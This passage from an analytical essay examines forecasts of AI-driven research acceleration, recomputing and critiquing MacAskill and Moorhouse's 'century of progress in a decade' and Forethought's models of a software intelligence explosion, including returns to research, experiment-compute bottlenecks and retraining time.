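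If Anthropic is right, its agents found in under a day something that few people had noticed in existing data, which is the kind of discovery Amodei expects intelligence to speed up most. If Mestre's drafts influenced the model, the 21 hours are weak evidence of how fast AI makes discoveries. Even on Anthropic's account, dividing four years by 21 hours would exaggerate the speedup, because Mestre says he first found the enzymes in 2022 and his group had been studying them since. He also says that both groups analysed data from the same 2022 experiment, and the 21 hours don't include the time it took to run it.

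OpenAI's work on brain disease has the same limit. The economist Noah Smith, who expects AI to eliminate almost all the time scientists spend on theory, describes it on his blog, Noahpinion. Thousands of agents analysed how switching off different genes affects cells in the mouse brain, a job that OpenAI's researchers estimated would take people months to a year. Biologists then have to test the agents' leads in experiments.

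### Could simulation replace experiments?

A computer model that predicted how a cell or a patient would respond could remove much of this waiting. Amodei hopes that better laboratory models, and perhaps simulations, will predict human responses well enough that drugs need fewer trials. More than a hundred scientists, including some at the Arc Institute and the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, are trying to build a "virtual cell".

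McCarty shares the hope but thinks computing alone cannot build such a model. Biologists often can't predict whether a plant gene will produce a working protein in *E. coli* without trying it, and they don't know what hundreds of the bacterium's own genes do. Most of their measurements capture a cell at a single moment, so a model cannot learn from them how the cell changes. The same genetic change can also have different effects. When researchers deleted one important gene in mice, about 40% died as newborns and the rest seemed normal. McCarty concludes that faster experiments and better measurements have to come first, though AI can help with both.

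Tests of existing models support his caution. In 2025 Constantin Ahlmann-Eltze, Wolfgang Huber and Simon Anders compared seven AI models that predict how a cell's gene activity changes when researchers alter one or two of its genes. None did better than simple methods, such as adding the separate effects of the two changes. AlphaFold is the best evidence against that caution, but it was trained on about 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had determined over five decades, and biologists have no comparable data for whole cells.

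McCarty deliberately leaves out animal tests and clinical trials, where simulation would save the most time. A model of a patient would have to cover the liver, the immune system and years of disease as well as the cell, because a drug can act as intended in every cell it reaches and still fail by damaging an organ it was not meant to treat.

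## MacAskill and Moorhouse's estimate of a century of technology in a decade

While Amodei examines what holds back one field, the philosopher Will MacAskill and his co-author Fin Moorhouse consider what would happen to research worldwide if AI did most of the thinking. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, published in March 2025, they conclude that the world would probably make a century of technological progress in less than ten years. They mean the progress people would otherwise make between 2025 and 2125 if the pace of the last hundred years continued, and they count scientific discoveries and other intellectual advances as well as inventions. The ten years begin soon after AI contributes as much to research as people do, whenever that is.

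### How fast AI's research labour grows

Human research effort grows by at most about 4% a year. The supply of AI research labour depends on several trends that are all far faster.

| What is growing | Growth per year | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power used to train leading models | 4.5-fold | Epoch AI's estimates since 2010 |
| Efficiency of training software | 3-fold | Less computing power needed for the same result |
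| Improvements made after initial training | 3-fold | An informal estimate by Anthropic |
| Efficiency of running a model of a given ability | about 10-fold | Falling prices |
| Computing power for running models | 2.5-fold | Growth in the stock of Nvidia chips |

At the end of 2022 OpenAI charged $20 for GPT-3.5 to process a million tokens (words or parts of words). By early 2025 a model that scored higher on a broad knowledge test cost about $0.04 for the same amount, one five-hundredth of the price.

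A company that can run a model ten times more efficiently, on 2.5 times as much hardware, can run 25 times as many copies. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore estimate that AI research labour would grow at least 25-fold a year. This estimate excludes improvements made after initial training, which would raise it to 75-fold, and any benefit from models becoming cleverer.

MacAskill and Moorhouse describe AI's labour as growing 600 times faster than human research effort, because it grows 2,400% a year and human effort grows 4%. Comparing doubling times gives a smaller ratio. Growth of 2,400% a year is a 25-fold increase, so AI's labour doubles every 11 weeks. Human research effort takes about 18 years to double, so AI's labour doubles about 80 times as often.

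The inputs are rough. Epoch AI's range for the growth of training compute between 2022 and 2024 runs from 1.5-fold to 11.8-fold a year. The price comparison uses one test and one small, cheap model, so it is far from a measure of the cost of research. A footnote in the paper describes a rule, drawn from studies of language models, that halving the cost of running a model takes four times the effective compute. Under that rule, a ten-fold yearly gain in effective compute would cut running costs only about 3.2-fold, and the number of AI researchers would grow about eight-fold a year instead of 25-fold.

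### When AI matches human researchers

This growth matters little while AI does only a small part of the world's research. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore look for the point of parity, when AI adds as much to research as doubling the number of human researchers would. In their example, 100,000 AI researchers as good as human experts start out alongside about ten million human researchers. With 25-fold growth a year, the AI researchers would match the human researchers in 17 months. With five-fold growth, it would take just under three years.

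MacAskill and Moorhouse think parity is likely within two decades and possible well within one. On a set of PhD-level science questions, GPT-4 did little better than random guessing, and 18 months later the best models beat experts. On machine-learning problems, AI matched specialists when both had up to about four hours. The length of tasks AI could complete was doubling every seven months. If that trend continued, AI could complete month-long tasks three to six years after the paper appeared. They acknowledge that such tests are tidier than real research.

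### How extra effort becomes progress

MacAskill and Moorhouse convert research effort (E) into technological progress using the standard equation, in which the growth rate of technology (A) is proportional to E^λ / A^β. They set λ at 0.75, which attributes part of the decline in researchers' productivity to crowding. They therefore use 2.4 for β instead of the 3.1 that Bloom and colleagues found without adjusting for crowding.

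With these values, 4% annual growth in effort supports technological growth of 0.75 × 4% / 2.4, or 1.25% a year. At ten times that pace, technology grows by 12.5% a year, and research gets harder by 2.4 × 12.5%, or 30% a year. Effort then has to grow by 30% / 0.75, or 40% a year, to sustain that pace.

Reaching the ten-fold pace also requires an initial jump in research effort. With the parallel penalty, effort must rise to 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5 times its starting level. After ten years of 40% annual growth from there, it is about 620 times its starting level. If effort grew smoothly instead, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that it would have to roughly double every year.

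The table solves their equation for other growth rates, starting from today's effort and holding each rate for ten years.

| Yearly growth in research effort | Effort after ten years | Progress in those ten years, at the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| 4%, as now | 1.5 times | 10 years |
| 24% | 8.6 times | 19 years |
| 2-fold | about 1,000 times | 81 years |
| 2.5-fold | about 9,500 times | 125 years |
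| 5-fold | about 10 million times | 280 years |
| 25-fold | about 95 trillion times | 660 years |
| 100-fold | 10^20 times | 990 years |

The results differ slightly from the paper's, which gives more than 300 years for five-fold growth. With five-fold growth, progress passes ten times the old pace about two years after parity and reaches about 40 times by the end of the decade.

Progress stays that fast only while effort keeps growing. If effort levelled off after the ten years, the pace would fall from 40-fold to 18-fold within a year, and to about three-fold nine years after that.

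### If AI improvement slows

In MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative case, AI research effort grows five-fold a year. They assume that AI reaches parity just as training runs stop growing for lack of electrical power, that AI does not set off a loop of self-improvement, and that the other trends slow by about 30%. Each year, better software then allows 2.5 times as many AI researchers, and extra chips double that number. Their table gives a total increase of ten million-fold over the decade, though a later passage gives ten billion. In their aggressive case, AI does improve itself, and effort keeps growing 25-fold a year.

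It is odd for a power shortage to halt the growth of training runs while companies install a thousand times as many chips to run the finished models. But the conclusion does not need both better software and more chips. With no new chips, better software alone gives 2.5-fold growth and 125 years of progress. With no better software, a yearly doubling of chips gives 81 years. MacAskill and Moorhouse write in their summary for Forethought's newsletter that for business to go on as usual, the trends would have to "grind to a halt".

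MacAskill and Moorhouse also write that even if AI progress slowed by a factor of 100, total research labour would still grow far more rapidly than before. This is easy to misread, because their estimate of a century of progress in a decade would still hold after a large slowdown, but not one of that size. A hundredth of 2,400% is 24% a year, which is six times the human rate. In the equation, that growth produces only 19 years of progress in a decade, a speedup of about two. If AI's labour instead took a hundred times as long to double, it would grow by only 3.3% a year, slightly less than human effort does now.

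### Why they stop at ten-fold

The paper argues for only one century of progress in a decade, although its conservative case gives about three. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill said a century in a decade was the bar the paper sets. He thinks the real figure could be much larger, "many centuries, or even 1,000 years". According to a note in the paper, a century may also be an understatement, and a better comparison might be the past thousand years, which brought the printing press, calculus and the theory of evolution.

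The lower bar of ten-fold progress suits MacAskill and Moorhouse's purpose, which is to persuade governments and others to prepare. They think institutions would struggle even at that pace, since people would not make decisions any faster. The lower bar also leaves a wide margin for error. They estimate that a ten-fold pace takes about a thousand times the effort, and they multiply that by ten to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment. Their conservative case still supplies a thousand times more effort than this.

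There is no such margin for a thousand years of technological progress in a decade. Research effort would have to grow about a hundred-fold every year for ten years, which is four times the yearly rate in MacAskill and Moorhouse's aggressive case. Cleverer AI researchers might close the gap, but their estimate doesn't count them. The equation also comes from a period when the world's research effort rose about 20-fold in 90 years, and nobody knows whether it still holds when effort rises by a factor of 10^20.

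### Some fields would move much faster than others

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect some fields to speed up less than ten-fold. They expect the largest gains where researchers can work by reasoning, simulation or reanalysing old data, as in mathematics, computer science and computational biology, and much smaller gains in particle physics and drug development. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that people might still not know what a good diet is, because the ideal trial would follow its subjects for 70 years.

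Even so, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that the slowest fields do not set the overall pace. They add up progress across fields, so even if medicine and particle physics made none, enough progress elsewhere could still amount to a century's worth. Jones and Tonetti instead treat the slowest part as a limit on the whole.

Adding up progress across fields is reasonable when they produce separate things, since a new theorem is worth having even if no new drug arrives. But if fields that depend on experiments account for four fifths of the progress people care about, and keep their old pace, the remaining fifth has to run 46 times faster for the average to reach ten-fold. The result may also look nothing like the technology that people would otherwise have had in 2125. MacAskill says the average should perhaps weight fields by importance. He is unsure how much knowing all of mathematics would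 change the world, but suspects it would matter less than the invention of the atomic bomb did.

He expects surprisingly fast progress in ideas outside science. Communism, atheism and universal human rights all changed societies, and people developed them mainly by argument, which AI could produce in quantity. He adds that people might adopt such ideas so slowly that the effect would be much smaller.

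AlphaFold shows how uneven a speedup can be. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that laboratories would have needed 80 years to determine the protein structures it predicted in one year. But laboratory measurements can show features that matter for drugs and that AlphaFold leaves out.

### Thinking without laboratories

Most research outside mathematics also needs equipment and people to operate it. To allow for this, MacAskill and Moorhouse combine thinking and physical inputs in a Cobb–Douglas formula. They give thinking a weight of 70%, roughly the share of American research spending that goes to labour. If physical inputs don't grow at all, thinking has to jump about 80-fold at first instead of 21.5-fold, then grow by 57% a year instead of 40%. By the same arithmetic as before, that comes to about 7,400 times the starting amount after ten years, close to the 10,000 they allow.

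The 70% is probably too high, because spending on labour includes technicians who feed mice and clean glassware, which AI on a computer cannot do. But even if thinking counted for only 40% of research, the ten-fold pace would take about two million times as much thinking, which is less than the ten million times as much available in the conservative case.

The choice of formula matters far more than the weight. Cobb–Douglas has an elasticity of substitution of one, so enough extra thinking can make up for any shortage of laboratories. With an elasticity of one half and the same 70–30 split, unlimited thinking in today's laboratories would multiply research effort by at most 3.3 and the pace of progress by at most about 2.5. With an elasticity of 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti use, it would speed up progress by at most about half. To make progress ten times faster at an elasticity of one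 half, the world would need at least six times as many laboratories and technicians at the start, and 40% more every year afterwards. Ten million times the thinking would not remove that requirement, so the estimate's margin for slower AI progress does not help here.

MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest other ways around a shortage of experiments besides moving people from desk work to experimental work. Companies would invest far more in equipment once thinking was nearly free, and better planning could get much more out of each experiment. If experiments were scarce, it would be worth using the equivalent of millions of years of human thought to choose and analyse them. MacAskill and Moorhouse also note that Einstein drew on thought experiments as much as physical ones to reach general relativity, and concentrated on that one problem for years.

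These answers are strongest for fields with plenty of unused data, and Insilico's and Ginkgo's results suggest that AI can choose experiments well. But hiring technicians and building laboratories takes years, and the estimate covers only a decade. Einstein's theory was also the work of one exceptional mind, so it supports the value of better thinking more than the value of a larger amount of it.

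MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a version of their model in which the result becomes doubtful. The economist Phil Trammell suggested to them that the parallel penalty might worsen as the workforce grows, until extra researchers had almost nothing useful to do but wait for experiments. In that version, the pace of progress rises with the logarithm of effort, so each ten-fold increase in researchers adds the same amount to the pace. Multiplying effort by ten million then makes progress about 13 times faster. They concede that their case "no longer seems clear", especially since this version ignores the growing difficulty of research. The case is weaker than they concede, because progress is 13 times faster only at the end of the decade. If effort grows five-fold a year, the average speedup over the ten years is about seven-fold.

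### Whether AI labour counts as researchers' labour

The calculation also assumes that twice as many AI researchers do twice as much research labour. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this reasonable but open to disagreement. They support it with a 2024 paper by Ekerdt and Wu, who attribute about half of the apparent parallel penalty among people to a fall in average ability as more people become researchers. The penalty may be milder for AI, because copies of a model don't get worse as their number grows. But the copies are also likely to have the same ideas and make the same mistakes, which could make the penalty harsher.

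One of their own examples also counts against simply adding up AI researchers. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world's strongest chess player, beat tens of thousands of people who voted on each move, with four world-class players suggesting options. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite the game to show that a cleverer AI can be worth more than many ordinary ones. It follows that many ordinary AI researchers may be worth much less than their headcount suggests.

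A more serious difficulty is that MacAskill and Moorhouse define parity both as AI contributing as much as a doubling of human researchers and as AI being able to do almost all the thinking in research. AI could reach these two points years apart. If Cotra is right that Anthropic's researchers now work as though they were about ten times as numerous, AI research at Anthropic passed the first kind of parity some time ago. It has not reached the second, since Claude led only 26% of the work in August. The rapid growth after parity depends on the second kind, because while people still have to direct and check the work, running 25 times as many copies gives them more to check, and the people become the bottleneck.

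MacAskill and Moorhouse mention a sceptical analysis by Almeida, Naudé and Sequeira but set it aside because it mostly models AI that cannot substitute for human researchers. That is fair, since their estimate is conditional on AI that can, but it means much of the dispute is about when such AI will arrive. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that the strongest argument against a large speedup is that a true human-level AI scientist may be very far away, and that humans could still be a bottleneck in most sciences even after AI has mastered mathematics.

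### The trends since March 2025

The trend that has changed most is the length of task AI can complete. MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote that it was doubling every seven months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* put it at roughly four months. At either rate, AI would reach month-long tasks nearer the start than the end of MacAskill and Moorhouse's range of three to six years. That would not necessarily mean parity in research, because Naam's figures for real research tasks at OpenAI and Google are in minutes.

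There is less public evidence about the inputs. Anthropic's training compute has kept growing at about its earlier rate. If Cotra's estimate is right, the company's software efficiency, which used to triple every year, is now rising nine-fold to 27-fold a year. These are rough figures for one company, and a slowdown elsewhere would not show up in them.

MacAskill and Moorhouse anticipated one possible slowdown. The web version of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes signs that larger initial training runs were yielding less than they used to, and that developers were getting more of their gains by training models to reason. They write that those gains must eventually slow to the rate at which total computing power grows. Anthropic's record so far shows no such slowdown.

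Running costs could also slow the acceleration. Toby Ord has argued that the hourly cost of AI's work on METR's longer tasks is rising and, for some models, is close to a human wage. If the best AI researchers cost as much as people, companies could not run millions of them. The usual reply is that new abilities start out expensive but quickly become cheap, as the fall in GPT-3.5's price illustrates. On that view, high costs would delay the acceleration by a year or two. The delay would be longer if the most useful research always required the newest and most expensive models.

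MacAskill thinks that if the acceleration comes later than he expects, the most plausible reason is that people chose to slow it down. Countries have held back from cloning humans without a world government to stop them, and China jailed He Jiankui after he produced gene-edited twins. Restrictions on AI might accumulate in the same way, through many small rules. But he expects that the pressure to proceed will grow as the technology improves, because more countries could proceed on their own. He admits that superforecasters do not share his views.

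## Forethought's model of AI improving its own software

MacAskill and Moorhouse's scenario of a century's progress in a decade does not depend on AI improving itself. Other researchers at Forethought have separately studied how fast AI would advance if AI systems did all AI research and nobody added any chips, so that all progress had to come from better software.

### Why the loop can speed up or fade

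In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson use a toy example to explain how AI could speed up its own improvement. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the efficiency of AI software. After two months, the same chips can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes three papers, the pair finish it in six weeks. If every later doubling also takes 1.5 times as many papers as the one before, each takes three quarters as long, and software would improve without limit within eight months.

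If each doubling instead takes three times as many papers as the last, the two researchers need three months to write six papers, the four who follow need four and a half months to write 18, and progress slows. The tipping point is where each doubling takes exactly twice as much work as the last, because the number of AI researchers also doubles each time.

The returns to software research, r, summarize this in one number. The value of r is about 1.7 in the accelerating example, about 0.6 in the fading one, and 1 at the tipping point.

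Software progress can be fast for a while even if it is slowing down. If r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software improves about 30-fold in under a year. Eth and Davidson think leading AI systems may now improve by a similar amount each year, but that includes gains from more and better chips.

### The equation

Davidson and Houlden simulate AI improving its own software in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). The simulation begins when an AI company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally able AI researchers, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, which gives the company 900 times as much thinking. They assume that the company never pauses for safety checks or to let people catch up.

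Their equation is a version of the one economists use for technology in general:

dS/dt = a × [L^α × C^(1−α)]^λ × S^(1−β)

Here S is the level of AI software, L is the amount of thinking, C is the computing power for experiments, and a is a constant. The exponent α sets how much thinking matters compared with experiments, while λ and β again stand for the parallel penalty and diminishing returns. Because AI does all the thinking, L grows in proportion to S, while C stays fixed. Better software therefore supplies more researchers but leaves them harder problems. Combining the two effects gives a rule for the time that each doubling of software takes:

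next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p × (1/r − 1))

In this rule, p = αλ and r = αλ/β. The central values are 0.5 for α, 0.6 for λ and 0.25 for β, so p is 0.3 and r is 1.2. The value of p sets how quickly the doublings get shorter or longer.

Software cannot improve forever, so Davidson and Houlden lower r by the same amount after each doubling until it reaches zero at the limit. They admit this could be badly wrong in either direction. Returns might collapse early if further gains needed enormous experiments, or stay high until software was close to its limit.

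### Where the numbers come from

Davidson and Houlden used several methods to estimate the initial speedup. When asked directly, five AI researchers gave answers that imply software progress about ten times as fast. When the same researchers estimated the gains from each source separately, their answers implied a speedup of 28. The equation gives 15, and a calculation based on how much researchers expect to slow down with a tenth of the computing power gives 21. The AI Futures Project's analysis, which looks at better AI researchers, gives figures in the hundreds. Davidson and Houlden chose a range of 2 to 32 with a median of eight, lower than most of these results, partly because earlier AI systems will already have found some of the easy improvements. That seems right, since Cotra estimates that Anthropic's software was already improving two to three times as fast as before.

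Forethought estimated r by adjusting a measurement from image recognition, where training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times each time the number of researchers doubled.

| Step | r after the step |
|---|---|
| Measured for image recognition | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes AI more capable | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve models after initial training | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
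| Researchers have no larger machines on which to find new methods | 1.7 |
| Researchers will have used up easier improvements by 2030 | 1.2 |

The result depends heavily on judgement. Davidson and Houlden double r in the second row because small machine-learning experiments suggest a factor of about 1.7 and studies of human productivity suggest 2.5. Without that doubling, r ends at 0.6 and progress fades, but if the last two steps are left out instead, r ends at three and progress explodes. Because of this uncertainty, they give a range of 0.4 to 3.6, and r is above one in about 58% of it. Estimates for other kinds of software that Forethought collected from Epoch AI vary just as much, from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve problems in logic.

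The distance to the limit is the least certain number. Forethought assumes that training the first AI able to replace all human AI researchers takes about 10^28 calculations. The human brain does roughly 10^24 in a lifetime of learning, so training could become about 10,000 times more efficient before it matched human learning. Davidson and Houlden widen this estimate to between 100 and 1 million times.

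AI could also learn more efficiently than people do. People read far less than an AI could, spend much of their time on things that have nothing to do with AI research, and often learn from poor explanations. Evolution also had to build brains from slow cells that can adjust only the connections near them. Davidson and Houlden estimate that removing these limits would bring another 4 to 10 factors of ten, for a total of 6 to 16. For comparison, the largest measured gain they found was a hundred-fold over three years, for training a model as good as GPT-2.

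A reader of the LessWrong version of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* asked why better data could improve learning "3x and plausibly 300x" but not three thousand or three million times. The paper has no good answer and describes its estimate as guesswork. The assumed limit on software improvement matters a great deal, because a developer can't make ten years of progress from software with only eight years of improvement left. When the limit ranges from 6 to 16 years, it alone rules out ten years of progress in 40% of simulations.

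### One run by hand

The model's central values are an initial speedup of eight, r of 1.2, p of 0.3 and a limit 11 factors of ten away. Davidson and Houlden assume that software doubled every three months before the speedup, so at first it doubles every 11.4 days.

Developers' effective compute has grown about ten-fold a year, so 11 factors of ten equal 11 years of AI progress at the old pace. Half of that progress came from better software and half from more computing power. At its old pace, software alone would need 22 years, or 88 doublings, to make the same progress.

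For the second doubling, the exponent is 0.3 × (1/1.2 − 1), or −0.05. Since 2^−0.05 is 0.966, the second doubling takes 11.0 days. Then r falls by 1.2/88 to 1.186, and the third doubling takes 10.7 days. The table continues this calculation. The last column halves the speed of software progress because chips, which used to supply the other half of overall progress, no longer improve or increase in number.

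| Doublings so far | Time since the start | r | Time for the next doubling | Software progress, old pace = 1 | All AI progress, old pace = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.20 | 11.4 days | 8.0 | 4.0 |
| 8 | 2.7 months | 1.09 | 9.2 days | 10.0 | 5.0 |
| 15 | 4.7 months | 1.00 | 8.6 days | 10.7 | 5.3 |
| 29 | 9.0 months | 0.80 | 11.7 days | 7.8 | 3.9 |
| 35 | 11.7 months | 0.72 | 17 days | 5.4 | 2.7 |
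| 46 | 22.3 months | 0.57 | 58 days | 1.6 | 0.8 |

Nearly all of the speedup comes from the initial jump, since the pace then rises by only a third before r falls below one, less than five months in. In the first year software doubles about 35 times, which is 4.4 years of AI progress at the old pace. The second year brings about 1.4 years of progress, and by then the feedback loop is weakening, with software only about halfway to its limit.

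### What the simulations found

Davidson and Houlden ran the model many times with inputs drawn at random from their ranges.

| Progress at the old pace | Made within one year | Made within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

Forethought's researchers conclude that, averaged over a year, AI progress could easily be more than three times as fast as before and might be more than ten times as fast. They don't expect it to be thirty times as fast without a new paradigm. Thirty years of progress in one year would require efficiency to improve by 30 factors of ten, almost twice their highest estimate of the improvement still possible. A new kind of AI that became much more capable without much more effective compute could get around this limit.

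Three years of AI progress in one year would be a large jump, and it would start from AI that already matched the people who build it. It took about three years to get from GPT-2 to the first ChatGPT, and about as long again to reach OpenAI's reasoning model o3.

In one variant of the model, AI speeds up research gradually over five years instead of all at once. This raises the probability of ten years of progress in one year to 32%, though mostly because Davidson and Houlden also gave that variant a higher r and a more distant limit. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation. It leaves out the growth in computing power that would probably continue, which makes the figures conservative, and human delays, which makes them optimistic.

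Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI, reached a similar answer in 2024 with a simpler argument. In *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays, he estimated that automated AI researchers could make a decade of progress in algorithms within a year. He did not expect the speedup to match the enormous increase in research effort, but thought ten-fold was plausible. His figure covers only software, and Forethought counts ten years of software progress as about five years of AI progress, close to the 4.4 years in the run above.

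### A ceiling near a hundred-fold

The equation limits how far software can improve but not how fast. If r starts at 2.4 and the other inputs stay the same, software progress peaks at about 460 times its old pace, with a doubling every five hours. Testing improvements that quickly seems implausible.

A separate argument implies a much lower ceiling. Davidson and Houlden's equation has an elasticity of substitution (σ) of one between thinking and experiments. If σ is below one, the fixed computing power for experiments limits the pace of progress. When thinking and experiments matter equally at the start, progress can reach at most 2^(σ/(1−σ)) times its old pace.

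| Elasticity of substitution, σ | Fastest possible software progress, old pace = 1 |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.67 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 16 |
| 0.87 | about 100 |
| 0.9 | 512 |
| 1 | no ceiling |

A ceiling of about a hundred-fold therefore requires an elasticity of about 0.87. That is a small departure from the equation, and most of Davidson and Houlden's results would still hold, since their yearly averages are far below that ceiling. An elasticity of 0.8 would rule out ten years of AI progress in one year from software alone, because software progress would never be more than 16 times as fast. An elasticity of two thirds would rule out even three years of progress in one.

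The time experiments take also points to a ceiling of this order. At a hundred times the old pace, software doubles every 22 hours, so AI researchers would have less than a day to find improvements worth a doubling, test them and start using them. That is conceivable with small models, but a training run that now takes three months would also have to finish in less than a day. AI researchers would have nine days per doubling at ten times the old pace, and about two hours at a thousand times.

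### Does computing power for experiments block the loop?

In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu got two conflicting estimates of the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power. One implies that the two replace each other easily. The other implies that more of one is of little use without more of the other, in which case AI could not sustain an acceleration through software alone.

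The number of useful experiments a developer can run depends on how large those experiments must be. Suppose a developer's total computing power and the size of its largest training run both grow ten-fold. If researchers can learn what they need from small models, they can run ten times as many useful experiments as before, but if they can trust only experiments close to the size of the largest run, they can run no more than before. Chan and colleagues explain that, in Whitfill and Wu's analysis, more efficient software does not remove this bottleneck by itself, because it reduces the computing power needed for experiments and for training in the same proportion.

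The transformer design brings large gains in big models and fairly small gains in small models, so researchers who tested it only at small scale could have missed its value. But researchers can already predict the performance of large models from much smaller ones, and better methods might extend those predictions. Davidson and Houlden add that improvements made after initial training depend much less on huge experiments. They also point out that software has kept improving in recent years even though the number of full-size experiments has not grown.

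That last observation weakens the case for a complete block, but the number of human researchers also grew over those years, and they may have been using experiments that a larger AI workforce would soon exhaust. To allow for fixed computing power, Davidson and Houlden hold C constant and cut r twice, from four to three and then to 1.7. But they keep the disputed assumption that the elasticity is one. Chan and colleagues want companies to disclose how they divide their research spending between people, experiments and running AI researchers, which could settle the dispute better than any new model.

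### The time it takes to train a new model

Retraining is another possible obstacle, since AI researchers can't use a better successor until it has been trained. In another variant, Forethought requires the length of training runs to halve every time the pace of software progress doubles. The developer then has to use some of its efficiency gains to finish training sooner instead of making the model more capable. If the pace would otherwise double after every five doublings of software, it doubles after every six instead. The results hardly change. The chance of three years of progress in one year is 57%, and the chance of ten years of progress in one year is 19%.

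This assumes that training can keep getting shorter. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) focuses on what happens if it cannot. In the usual equations, AI improves continuously, but a real developer improves it in steps, and each step takes time. Ord calls the time each cycle of the loop takes the generation time, by analogy with populations and epidemics.

Ord proves that AI can improve without limit by some fixed date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough. Bigger improvements in each generation can't make up for a fixed delay. If each generation takes at least a month, there can be at most 12 a year, and even enormous gains from each add up to a finite total.

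He expects the generation time to stop shrinking eventually. AI can redesign the programs around a model in seconds, but that changes only a small part of the system and would probably soon stop helping. Better initial training takes months, and a new generation of chip-making machines can take decades. Progress would accelerate as AI took over from people, hold at a high, steady rate once generations were as short as possible, and slow near the limits of the technology.

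The steady rate could still be very high. If each generation brought a ten-fold gain in effective compute, equal to a year of progress at the old pace, then monthly generations would make progress 12 times as fast. A hundred-fold speedup would require a new generation every 3.7 days. Ord does not estimate the shortest generation, but he suggests requiring AI companies to report theirs. He also shows that nobody can tell from a limited period of acceleration whether it will end in an explosion. This applies to the doubling that METR measured at Anthropic.

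### The ten-fold estimate from 2026

In the calculation by Chan and colleagues, AI progress becomes ten times faster in about a year and a half, which looks more dramatic than Davidson and Houlden's central run. The calculation uses almost the same method with different inputs, and it is not independent of Forethought's work because Davidson and Eth are among its authors.

The two models differ mainly in the parallel penalty. Davidson and Houlden assume that doubling the amount of thinking raises the pace of software progress by about 23% (p = 0.3). Chan and colleagues use an exponent of 1.4, so the same doubling makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Their r is about 1.4, not much higher than Davidson and Houlden's 1.2. If Chan and colleagues' exponent were 0.3 and their r stayed the same, each doubling would take 94% as long as the last instead of 76%, and the ten-fold pace would take about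 six years to arrive.

They also leave out the initial jump from replacing people with a much larger AI workforce, which accounts for most of the speed in the run above. Adding it would make their estimate more dramatic. The limits to software would make it less dramatic, as would shortages of computing power and data, which they ignore for simplicity. They say that r must eventually fall below one, but not when. The estimate also covers only software. If chips had supplied half of earlier progress and kept improving at their old rate, a ten-fold pace for software would mean a 5.5-fold pace for AI as a whole.

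The data for r are consistent with either outcome. Chan and colleagues average three central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9, but only one of the three 90% intervals lies entirely above one. Some of the estimates also counted only people who had published in a field as its researchers, which leaves out people in neighbouring fields whose ideas helped.

### More AI researchers or better ones

In all of these calculations, a cleverer AI counts as a larger number of ordinary ones. Tadepalli finds this usual assumption implausible for AI research, because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models.

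Tadepalli therefore separates efficiency (how much work AI does with a given amount of computing power on tasks it can already do) from capability (the share of research tasks it can do). If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit progress. Greater capability without greater efficiency spreads the same computing power across more tasks and adds no AI labour.

He expects slow efficiency gains to be a more likely obstacle to a self-sustaining loop than slow learning of new tasks. Each doubling of research effort has roughly doubled efficiency, a return of 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. In 37% of his simulations, AI learned new tasks fast enough to sustain the loop but did not become efficient fast enough. The reverse happened in only 7%. The rate of efficiency improvement accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than all the other factors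 he varied combined. The loop never sustained itself in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency gains, but it did in 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

Ord also distinguishes the two, and thinks a model of efficiency alone gives something like a lower bound, because AI researchers could always choose to make AI more intelligent instead. But Ord is discussing models in which AI already matches people at all of AI research, so extra intelligence is a bonus, whereas Tadepalli starts with AI that can do only some of the work and has to show that it will learn the rest.

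### What faster AI software would do for other fields

If AI makes four years of progress in one, medicine and physics gain more and better AI researchers, but they don't automatically progress four times as fast. Forethought cites Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that a million-fold increase in effective compute, about six years of AI progress, might let a company run a thousand times as many AI researchers, each considerably more capable and thinking four times as fast. That is 4,000 times as much thinking, without counting their greater ability.

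Suppose AI already did the thinking in another field, and the field received this increase while its laboratories and technicians stayed the same. With MacAskill and Moorhouse's parallel penalty and weights, the field would speed up by these amounts at first, before its problems got harder.

| Kind of field | Speedup from 4,000 times as much thinking |
|---|---|
| Thinking is the only input | about 500-fold |
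| Thinking counts for 70%, elasticity of 1 | about 78-fold |
| Thinking counts for 70%, elasticity of 0.5 | about 2.5-fold |

The same burst of AI progress could therefore transform mathematics but make an experimental science only a few times faster. A field would also need access to the chips, which in Forethought's model are used to improve AI. A company that moved half of them to cancer research would have half as many left for improving AI.

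Better software may also improve some abilities more than others. Much recent progress has come from training AI on problems whose answers a computer can check. Ord warns that AI may stop improving where computers can't check the answers, so even unlimited effective compute might not produce a system better than people at everything.

Once software neared its limits, the number of AI researchers could grow only as fast as companies installed chips. At the 2.5-fold yearly growth that MacAskill and Moorhouse start from, their equation would still give a century of progress in a decade.

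## AI 2027 and its multipliers from five-fold to two-thousand-fold

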